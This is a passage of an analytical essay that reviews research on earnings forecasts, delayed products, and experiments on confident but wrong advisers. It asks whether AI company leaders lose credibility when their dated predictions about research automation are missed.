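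A study of the due date alone could also miss the effect of a failed prediction. By the autumn of 2020 hardly anyone still expected a million robotaxis by December, so the end of the year brought no news. Researchers could use prices on forecasting sites to find the days when traders lost confidence in a prediction, or study the days when a grader or the company announced the outcome.

Any estimate of the reputational penalty for a missed prediction would have to exclude the effect of the delay itself. A delay in powerful AI would hurt Anthropic's business whoever had predicted an earlier date. A listed rival whose leader never gave a date could serve as a comparison, since it would face the same delay without the embarrassment. If news of the delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 3 percent and an otherwise similar rival's by 2 percent, the one-point difference would be an estimate of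 the penalty. The rival would need to depend on research automation about as much as Anthropic does, but Anthropic is so far the only listed company devoted to making frontier models.

The share price's response to a leader's next prediction is a more direct test of whether investors have lost belief in her. If her first dated prediction raised the price by 3 percent and a similar one after two misses raised it by 1 percent, investors had come to trust her predictions less. The test needs several predictions of about the same size from each leader. Musk has made enough to start with, although investors also learned more about self-driving between them.

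A grader could improve on both methods by choosing at random which predictions to grade publicly. Famous misses are more likely to be graded, so a simple comparison of graded and ungraded predictions would mix the effect of the grade with the effect of fame. Suppose that someone listed 200 predictions by company leaders that had come due, drew 100 at random, and publicised the outcomes of only those. Any later difference between the two groups, in how far prices moved on the leaders' next claims or how many recruits accepted job offers, would be due to the publicity. If the same leaders appeared often in the list, the draw would have to select leaders instead of predictions, since a grade on one of Musk's dates affects how people hear the others.

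## Evidence from company earnings forecasts and delayed products

To find out whether investors believe a leader less after a missed prediction, researchers need many predictions from the same person and a reliable record of how each turned out. AI leaders have made too few. Managers of listed companies have made thousands, because many of them publicly forecast earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for the coming quarter or year. The results come out within months, and outside auditors check the annual figures. Databases record the forecast, the result, the share price before and after, and the date the chief executive left.

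American regulators have long disagreed about whether reputation keeps these forecasters honest. According to Rogers and Stocken's *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2002), the SEC kept forecasts out of company filings until 1973 because it doubted that market forces would make managers truthful. In 1979 it began to protect forecasts in filings from lawsuits. Congress extended this protection in 1995, in the Act that later protected Musk's timetable for self-driving cars. Opponents of the Act called it a "license to lie". Whether they were right depends on how much managers lose by forecasting badly.

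### How a record changes the next reaction

Williams (1996) did early work on whether a good record makes a manager's next forecast more persuasive. According to Rogers and Stocken, she studied how stock analysts revise their own earnings estimates after a manager gives a forecast. When the forecast was higher than analysts had expected, they considered how useful the manager's earlier forecasts had been. When it was lower, they accepted it whatever the manager's record. *Management Earnings Forecasts as Anticipatory Impression*, a doctoral dissertation, also reported that investors' reactions varied with the frequency and accuracy of a company's earlier forecasts. *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (Hutton and Stocken, 2021) is a more recent study of the question.

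Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, argued that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They imagined one manager whose forecasts are always three cents below the result, and another whose forecasts are a cent too low half the time and a cent too high the other half. The second manager is more accurate, but the first is more useful because investors can add three cents to get the result. If investors expect 50 cents and the first manager forecasts 48, they should raise their estimate to 51. If the second manager forecasts 48, the result could be 47 or 49, so they should lower their estimate, but with less confidence.

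They tested this on 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010, all by chief executives who had given forecasts for at least six of the previous eight quarters. They called executives consistent if their errors over those two years had varied less than the errors in analysts' consensus forecasts, and accurate if they had come closer to the result than analysts more than half the time. Consistent executives made 85 percent of the forecasts, and accurate ones made only 49 percent. The researchers then compared how far the shares moved in the three days around each new forecast with how much news the forecast contained, corrected for predictable bias.

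Suppose the chief executive of a company with a $100 share price forecasts quarterly earnings 40 cents higher than analysts expected. Hilary and colleagues' estimates imply that the shares would rise by about 0.75 percent if the executive had been neither consistent nor accurate, and by about 2.4 percent if the executive had been consistent. A record of accuracy would add about 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in their data. Consistency still multiplied the reaction by about two and a half when they used another method of correcting for bias. When they left consistency out, accuracy did seem to matter, which may be why earlier researchers credited it. Analysts followed the same pattern when they revised their own estimates.

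An erratic executive's forecasts have less than half the influence on the share price that a consistent executive's have. But an executive whose forecasts are wrong by the same amount every time loses very little influence. Reputation therefore gives managers much more reason to be predictable than to be unbiased. Hilary and colleagues thought that managers skilled enough to be consistent might even have reason to bias their forecasts more, because that would signal their skill more clearly. Institutions and experienced analysts responded more to consistency, while private investors and inexperienced analysts gave more weight to accuracy.

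The bias in this sample was mostly towards caution, with only 20 percent of the forecasts higher than the result, so the findings apply mainly to executives who habitually promise too little. If an AI leader's dates were always nine months too early, a listener could still use them by adding nine months. That doesn't work for Musk's dates for unsupervised driving, because it has repeatedly failed to arrive and nobody can calculate the usual delay.

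### When investors can't tell bias from bad luck

Rogers and Stocken studied when managers bias their forecasts. They used each company's first forecast of annual earnings for each year from 1996 to 2000. The sample had 955 forecasts by 600 companies, made on average 191 days before the financial year ended. Rogers and Stocken measured the error in each forecast by subtracting actual earnings per share from the forecast and dividing by the share price. On average the forecasts were too high, by 1.5 percent of the share price when the news was good and 1.8 percent when it was bad, a difference that could be due to chance.

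Rogers and Stocken considered two motives for misleading forecasts. Managers of a failing company want investors and directors to think their rescue plan is working. Companies in an industry that a few firms dominate may want to look less profitable than they are, to keep new competitors away. Investors can't easily identify a dishonest manager if even an honest one would often be wrong, so Rogers and Stocken also measured how hard each company's earnings were to predict. They combined several signs, such as how much analysts disagreed, how erratic analysts' past errors had been and how wide a range the manager forecast.

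Their results fit both motives. When earnings were harder to predict, forecasts from financially distressed companies were more optimistic relative to those from healthy companies, and forecasts from companies in concentrated industries were more pessimistic relative to those from other companies. The estimates were 9.0 and 3.3 times their standard errors, and a ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts made further ahead of year-end were also more optimistic.

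Sincere hope could explain part of the distressed companies' optimism. A manager who has staked a career on a rescue plan may believe in it, and unpredictable earnings leave more room for hope. Hope is a weaker explanation for the pessimism of companies in concentrated industries, since few people convince themselves that a comfortable business is doing badly. That pessimism is therefore better evidence that managers deliberately shade their forecasts, even though the statistical result was stronger for distressed companies.

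In Rogers and Stocken's sample, a manager's last forecast error was a poor guide to the next one. The estimate had the expected sign but was only 1.5 times its standard error. Hilary and colleagues, by contrast, found that executives' forecasting habits were steady enough for investors to correct for them. The length of the record probably explains much of the difference. In Rogers and Stocken's sample, 62 percent of companies appeared in only one of the five years, whereas every executive in the later study had a record of at least six quarters.

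When a company forecast good news, investors reacted less in the four days around the forecast if the company's circumstances pointed to an optimistic bias, and the share price needed no further correction over the next 30 trading days. Bad-news forecasts were just as biased, but investors took them at face value. If a bad-news forecast was predictably too optimistic, the shares drifted down over the following weeks.

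Michel (2014), in *Stock Market Overreaction to Management Earnings Forecasts*, found a correction in the other direction. Disappointing forecasts brought an abnormal return of −5.9 percent, but stocks recovered 1.9 percentage points of that within two months. The two results are compatible because Michel measured the average reaction to disappointing forecasts, while Rogers and Stocken compared reactions to more biased and less biased forecasts. In both cases, the price change in the first few days is an imperfect measure of what investors eventually conclude.

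Rogers and Stocken concluded that market forces were not enough to deter self-serving forecasts after the 1995 Act, and kept this conclusion in the version published in 2005. Their evidence also supports a weaker form of the reputation argument, since managers biased their forecasts less when investors could judge them more easily. Stocken made this point to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, but warned against concluding from "this very small study" that the law should change.

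People paid to check companies' forecasts may also have reasons to accept them. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted their banks to win business from the companies they covered gave managers' forecasts more weight than the forecasts' credibility justified, particularly before share offerings. The analysts' own estimates became less accurate, but on average their banks benefited by winning the underwriting work. Banks that hope to handle OpenAI's listing have the same reason not to challenge its predicted dates.

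### Jobs and bonuses

Managers can also lose their jobs over forecast errors. Lee, Matsunaga and Park (2012), in *Management Forecast Accuracy and CEO Turnover*, found that when a company was performing poorly, its chief executive was more likely to leave if the company's forecast errors had been large. This held for forecasts that were too low as well as those that were too high. The researchers inferred that boards treat forecasting as a sign of managerial ability. The penalty is to a reputation for competence, since a manager who forecasts too little profit is not exaggerating the company's prospects. The effect was concentrated among less entrenched executives, whom a board can remove more easily.

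Matsumura, Shin and Wu (2009) found in *The Effect of Missing Quarterly Earnings Benchmarks on Chief Financial Officer Turnover* that finance chiefs also lost bonuses and suffered in their careers when quarterly earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts or of the same quarter a year earlier. These benchmarks were not the finance chiefs' own predictions, so the penalty was for poor results as much as for poor forecasting. *Long horizon institutional investors and the relation between missing quarterly analyst forecasts* describes dismissal as an extreme and infrequent punishment for chief executives that appears to be only weakly connected with performance. A modest increase in this small risk may not deter many of them.

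AI leaders currently have some protection from this penalty. Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly, and its public shareholders can't outvote the founders, though directors elected by a trust make up most of the board. Tesla's shareholders approved a huge new pay plan for Musk after a decade of missed dates. If boards behave as Lee and colleagues found, they will overlook missed dates while business is good and hold them against a leader if business turns bad. A miss in 2026 could then matter in 2029, long after people had stopped looking for its effect on the share price.

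### Products that ship late

A company that promises a product by a certain date sets a target much like OpenAI's. Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, collected 101 cases in which companies failed to meet such promises, and measured the abnormal change in each company's market value around the day the delay became public. The average fall was 5.25 percent, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Its size varied with how competitive the industry was and how large and diversified the company was.

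A fall that large would be easy to detect. If share prices vary from day to day by 3.5 points for unrelated reasons, as in the earlier example, an average over 101 cases has a standard error of about 0.35 points. Ten delays would have been enough to detect the fall. So if nobody can find a comparable drop after AI leaders' missed predictions, a shortage of cases may not be the only explanation.

However, the fall in value also reflects the sales a company loses because of the delay. According to Georgia Tech, Singhal's university, a later study he worked on found that delay announcements reduced shareholder value by about 12 percent. The researchers also found lower profitability, with a median decline in return on sales of 1.5 to 3.1 percent, and considered the market's reaction "quite rational given the impact of delays on profitability". If lost profit accounts for the whole fall, investors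 did not punish the broken promise itself. The shares would have fallen just as far if the managers had never named a date, provided that investors had expected the product at the same time.

Late products are common enough that a delay need not destroy trust. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced in advance and released between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent were more than three months late. Suppose candid speakers miss that often and promotional ones miss 60 percent of the time. An audience that is 70 percent sure of a speaker's candour should still be about 65 percent sure after one miss. This fits the view that lost sales, rather than lost trust, explain most of the fall in share prices after a delay.

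Some companies deliberately mislead when they announce products early. Economists and marketing researchers call such announcements vaporware and have modelled when they are profitable. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treated the announcement as cheap talk and found that it can convey part of the truth about a product's quality when reputation is at stake. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* is about an established company that may falsely announce a product to keep a rival from developing the same one.

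Bao (2008) pointed out in *Vaporware* that announcing a product early persuades customers to wait instead of buying from a rival, but also persuades the company's own customers to stop buying its present product. Bao concluded that vaporware suits only companies with a good enough new product and a market share small enough that they lose few existing sales.

That cost hardly applies to research automation. OpenAI built its research intern for its own staff, so no customer would have cancelled a ChatGPT subscription to wait for it. An early date could still attract investors and discourage smaller laboratories from competing. These two aims conflict in the earnings studies, because investors like high forecasts but low ones deter potential competitors. A rival laboratory might also respond to an early date by working faster.

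### What carries over to research automation

Rogers and Stocken cite a model by Stocken (2000) in which a manager repeatedly issues forecasts to the market. The manager almost always tells the truth if he is patient enough, investors judge his forecasts over a long enough period, and the earnings report is a good enough check on them, though it need not be perfect. Research-automation targets fall short mainly on the last two conditions.

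| | Company earnings forecasts | OpenAI's research-automation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the result | The company, with auditors checking the annual figures | OpenAI, using its own measurements |
| Time until due | About six months for the annual forecasts of 1996–2000 | 11 months for the intern, 29 for the researcher |
| Forecasts per speaker | At least six in two years in the sample of Hilary and colleagues | Two |
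| Who defines the terms | Accounting rules, with some discretion for managers | OpenAI, which published its definition of an intern when it announced success |

Rogers and Stocken's finding implies that speakers with a reason to exaggerate will do so more when outsiders find it harder to judge their forecasts. Research automation is much harder to judge than earnings, and the 29 months that OpenAI allowed for its automated researcher are more than four times as long as the average wait in their sample. Both differences suggest a larger bias in the direction that suits the speaker. A laboratory that has to keep raising money has a reason to predict early dates. A laboratory that feared regulation might prefer to say that automated research was far away, as companies in concentrated industries play down their profits, so the direction of the bias depends on which motive is stronger.

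Applying the earnings findings to AI leaders' predictions extrapolates a long way beyond the data. Rogers and Stocken studied only forecasts that gave a number or a range, because they could compare these with actual earnings. They excluded vague forecasts such as "we are bullish about earnings this year", which make up a substantial share of what managers say. Much of what AI leaders say about research automation is similarly vague, and the earnings studies have no data on such statements.

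Rogers and Stocken didn't study companies that were about to raise money, citing a finding by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson (1995) that these companies' forecasts are unbiased because the threat of lawsuits is severe. This counts against the idea that leaders will exaggerate most just before a share sale, at least for statements that investors can check and sue over. It is less reassuring about statements made in a private funding round or a podcast interview.

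Bias may also go unrecorded when forecasters can define their own targets. Rogers and Stocken cite Kasznik (1999), who found evidence that managers adjust reported earnings to match their forecasts, within the limits that auditors and accounting rules allow. A laboratory that measures its own progress has no such limits. Suppose a leader gives a date a year earlier than she expects, then relaxes the definition of the target enough to meet that date. Her recorded error is zero, and a researcher using Rogers and Stocken's method would classify her as unbiased. If she did this for several targets, she would also look consistent, and investors who behaved like those in the study by Hilary and colleagues would give her next date more weight.

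Building such a record honestly would take a long time. If OpenAI set a target every 18 months, its sixth would come due seven and a half years after its first, whereas the executives in that sample gave six forecasts within two years. The record might also become uninformative before then, because the first targets concern AI that helps researchers and later ones would concern AI that replaces them, and accuracy on one kind of target is limited evidence of accuracy on the other.

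AI laboratories could compare each forecast with the outcome and explain the difference, as Stocken advised managers to do with earnings forecasts and audited results. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that investors might be more inclined to accept later forecasts from a manager who did this regularly. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it grades its own scenario. Amodei did not do this when he called his forecast about code "absolutely true".

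If Anthropic's leaders start to forecast its earnings after it lists on the stock market, researchers will be able to compare those forecasts with the dates the same people give for research automation. An optimistic temperament should make the earnings forecasts too high and the research dates too early. If the earnings forecasts proved unbiased but the research dates kept proving too early, weak checking would be a more likely cause than optimism or the difficulty of the subject, which alone should produce errors in both directions.

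## Experiments and records on how audiences treat wrong forecasters

Professional investors can look up how a manager's earlier earnings forecasts turned out, but most people who hear an AI leader name a date have no such record at hand and judge the date partly by how sure the speaker sounds. In psychology experiments, how much people lower their trust in a confident speaker who was wrong depends largely on how easily they can find out about the error.

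### Confident witnesses who made a mistake

People tend to start by believing confident speakers. Psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had people compare financial advisers' predictions about 24 fictional stocks. Participants thought the more confident adviser had been right more often, even when that was false, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the published version, Price (2004) called this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

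Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments in which college students judged confident and unconfident witnesses. In a case about a car accident, described in *The Psychologist*, students at first believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, students believed the unconfident one more.

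The students were judging calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches how often the speaker is right. In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between opposing witnesses, and found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. The logarithmic score combines confidence and accuracy in a roughly similar way. In the earlier example, a forecaster who missed fell 3 bits behind the sceptic after giving a 90 percent chance, but only 0.7 bits behind after giving 50 percent. Adults seem to have learned to judge speakers by calibration, since in the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated speakers but children of five and six did not.

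The witnesses' mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it changed whose account of the accident the students believed. This somewhat supports Redwood's worry that people who learn to discount Anthropic's statements about code may also discount its warnings.

### When finding out costs something

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, invented advisers so that they could vary confidence and accuracy separately. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant then received a weight range from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body photograph, along with the adviser's confidence in that range, and could revise the guess. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

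Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average and unconfident ones 30 percent. Some advisers were right about the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five, and participants saw the true weight each time. Participants later rated their advisers' credibility on a five-point scale:

| Adviser | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| Unconfident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

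The confident adviser lost 1.77 points for being wrong, about twice as many as the unconfident one. But even advisers who had been wrong every time kept much of their influence. Participants moved their guesses 54 percent of the way towards the inaccurate advisers' estimates, compared with 84 percent for accurate advisers, and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference to how far they moved. They may have kept listening because they knew the adviser had seen the better photograph. People who listen to the head of an AI laboratory also know that she has information they lack.

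The second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied how easily participants could check the advice. One group learned after every photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and another group never did. A third could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph, when the best possible guess earned two. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice:

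| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |

*The difference in the first row could be due to chance.*

Only 44 percent of the group that could buy the information ever did. Participants were less likely to check confident advisers. Thirty-five percent bought information about them at least once, compared with 53 percent for unconfident advisers. Confidence had no effect among buyers, but among those who never bought information, confident advisers moved guesses 83 percent of the way and unconfident ones 42 percent.

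The purchases suggest that a speaker can lower the detection probability d by sounding sure, whereas the honesty inequality treated d as a fixed feature of the audience. If d were the share of listeners who ever checked, then for a prediction due in a year with b = 1 and δ = 0.8, an unconfident leader would stay honest up to a gain from dishonesty of about 2.1, and a confident one only up to 1.4. Confidence also makes the penalty heavier if somebody does check, so sounding certain benefits a speaker most where checking is hardest, as it is for claims about what happens inside a laboratory.

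People's opinions of an adviser also did not reliably predict how they used the advice. Participants who never bought information gave their advisers fairly low average ratings, about 3 out of 5, but still largely followed the confident ones. A poll in which people said they distrusted AI executives would therefore not establish that they ignored the executives' predicted dates.

In the reputation experiment by Meloso and colleagues, evaluators overreacted to whether a report proved accurate. They also had trouble working out the reporters' strategies, which they would need to know to tell an honest mistake from a calculated one.

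### Competing to sound certain

The participants in Sah's experiments had one adviser each, but investors can choose between laboratories. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran three studies of people who sold advice. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competition made them more overconfident, even when some sellers were better than others.

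A 2009 New Scientist report, reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes what appears to be the same research. In each of eight rounds, volunteers guessing weights bought advice from one of four others. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

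A laboratory head raising money faces a similar choice. If she says she doesn't know when research automation will arrive, while a rival names a month, she risks losing the investor. This can happen even if all investors trust forecasters less after a miss, because the investor is comparing her with the rival, not with a perfect forecaster.

Repeated dealings can restrain people who gain from being followed. In the experimental joint ventures of *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), a leader knew more than the followers about the likely return and often gained more than they did when everyone invested. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending an investment that could have paid off. Sobel's theory predicts this behavior from a speaker who values being believed later, and the experiment is the best experimental evidence here that concern for credibility restrains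 people who want others' money.

Leaders may also be overestimating how much admitting uncertainty would hurt their reputations. Gaertig and Simmons had people rate advice about sports, such as a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs would win a game. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. Someone can say firmly that the odds are 60 percent, much as Jack Clark of Anthropic did for an AI that trains its own successor.

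A single probability forecast is hard to hold against the person who made it. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) described the "40 Per Cent Rule", a tactic the economist Nouriel Roubini used when he gave odds on a second American recession. A forecaster who says 40 percent can take credit if the event happens and deny a miss if it doesn't. Readers can judge the accuracy of such odds only over many forecasts, since about 8 of every 20 made at 40 percent should come true.

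The evidence is mixed on whether thoughtful listeners are harder to impress with confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. In Price's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking hard seemed more drawn to the extreme adviser.

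### The excuses experts give

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). They often did little better than chance. Simple algorithms did better than the experts, and people without expertise did worse (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

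In Tetlock's study, the experts with the highest media profiles were especially inaccurate. CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarised his book, attributes part of this to journalists, who favour decisive experts over those who weigh conflicting ideas. Tetlock's result suggests that errors did not keep these experts off the air, but it applies only loosely to Altman or Amodei, who are famous because they run large companies. Reporters would quote them even if they hedged.

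Tetlock also recorded how experts defended themselves after a miss, and AI leaders' statements resemble several of these defences:

- "I was nearly right." Amodei's claim that AI wrote 90 percent of the code on many teams at Anthropic comes close to this, though he never conceded a miss.
- "I was only wrong about the timing." Musk implied as much in July 2023 when he joked about his failed dates for self-driving and then gave another.
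- "It was the right mistake to make", because the opposite error would have been worse. Altman offered a version in advance when he said it was in the public interest to announce a goal that OpenAI might miss.
- "I was unlucky." OpenAI could have blamed the safety pause of summer 2026 for a late research intern, but it declared success and had no need to.

Any of these excuses can be true. AI forecasts do depend on luck, and a date that is off by six months may still be more useful than no date. One way to test an excuse is to see whether the speaker applies it evenly. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts on world politics readily accepted that history had almost gone another way when this rescued their forecasts, but rejected the idea when it threatened their theories. The tendency was stronger in experts who preferred simple, settled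 answers. A laboratory that excuses a late result as a near miss should also be willing to say how close it came to failing when it is on time.

Experts who make excuses are also slower to learn. Tetlock compared how far they changed their minds after a miss with how far they should have under Bayes' rule. The equivalent measure for an AI leader would be how far she moved her next date after a miss. Musk moved his dates for self-driving back by about a year at a time, which suggests that he learned little from each miss about how long the work would take.

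### Forecasters who called one big event

Audiences may reward forecasters for bold predictions that come true, even when their overall record is poor. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event tends to be a sign of poor judgment. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts by roughly 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey from July 2002 to July 2005, counting a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average. The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst record overall.

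Sung Won Sohn was one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited his prediction to a Californian jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 forecasters in the two preceding periods.

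An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that 5 of 100 outcomes are extreme. A bold forecaster predicts an extreme outcome 30 times and catches 4 of the 5, while a careful one predicts it twice and catches 1. The bold forecaster seems better at predicting extreme outcomes but has made 27 errors (26 false alarms and one missed event), compared with 5 for the careful one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang says that people who don't understand this may give awards to "a procession of cranks".

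The argument holds only if extreme outcomes are rare. If 40 of the 100 outcomes were extreme and both forecasters kept the same habits, the bold one would make about 24 errors and the careful one about 33. AI has surprised forecasters often enough that boldness may not be a bad sign in that field. In the Epoch AI survey, for example, AI companies' revenue surprised them. Kokotajlo's early forecast about chatbots is therefore weaker evidence of skill than newspapers suggested, and his team's published grades, which include the failures, are better evidence.

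In an interview reprinted in Marotta On Money's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell said he used the Wall Street Journal's forecasters because they had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. He contrasted them with sports commentators, whose job is to attract viewers. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same panel and found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions, possibly because people who sell forecasts under their own names gain more from attention. Some of the boldness that Denrell and Fang attributed to poor judgment could therefore have been deliberate.

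### Analysts rewarded for optimism

A forecaster's career can survive a mistake that everybody notices if employers reward something besides accuracy. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 stock analysts at some 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They counted a move to a more prestigious house as a promotion and to a less prestigious one as a demotion.

Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62 percent more likely than others to move down, and extremely accurate ones were about 52 percent more likely to move up. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than the consensus were 38 percent less likely to move down and 90 percent more likely to move up. If an ordinary analyst has a 10 percent chance of moving down, extreme inaccuracy would raise it to about 16 percent, and frequent optimism would bring it back to about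 10 percent if the two effects multiply.

The brokerage houses benefited from optimistic forecasts, which helped them win investment-banking work and sell shares. When an analyst's own house had underwritten the shares, demotion depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the preceding decade. Hong and Kubik mention that Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen, a cautious analyst of technology stocks, with Henry Blodget, who readily followed companies' own projections. Merrill later gave Blodget the coveted job of covering Microsoft, even after the dot-com shares he had championed collapsed.

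The people who decided these analysts' careers did not lose money on their forecasts. A laboratory's board and early backers are in a similar position before a share sale, since they gain if new buyers believe an early date for research automation. If the AI boom resembles the late 1990s in this respect, accuracy would matter least to a leader's career when the most money depended on her dates.

### From students and pundits to investors and governments

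None of these studies used an AI executive as the speaker. The witness experiments relied on college students, and over 90 percent of Sah's participants were students, playing for a chance at $100. Participants judged strangers over a few minutes, and every error was unambiguous, whereas Amodei's listeners had to decide whether he had been wrong at all.

Investors have far more at stake than these students, so they have more reason to pay for checks, and they have analysts and lawyers who can do them. But a venture fund can't buy a reliable measurement of research automation for half its winnings, because laboratories hold the data. When investors can't check, the closest match is the group that received no feedback, which found a confident adviser equally persuasive whether right or wrong. Hong and Kubik's study is the most direct evidence about financial professionals, and it found both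 a penalty for inaccuracy and a reward that can cancel it.

This evidence applies less directly to governments. Tetlock studied officials as forecasters, and none of these experiments tested them as listeners. Unlike the students, officials can also ask rival laboratories and independent researchers. But they have limited time and many subjects to cover, so they too may spend less effort checking whoever sounds most certain. Compulsory reporting would help because it would supply the feedback without anyone having to ask for it.

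Researchers could test the question at modest cost by showing people a leader's real forecast, such as Amodei's, and then randomly showing some of them Redwood's verdict, some the leader's own claim to have been right, and some both. Participants would rate the leader and also bet a small sum on his next predicted date, because Sah and colleagues found that ratings and behaviour can diverge. If ratings varied as much as in their experiments, about 100 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points, half the gap they found between confident and unconfident advisers who had been wrong.
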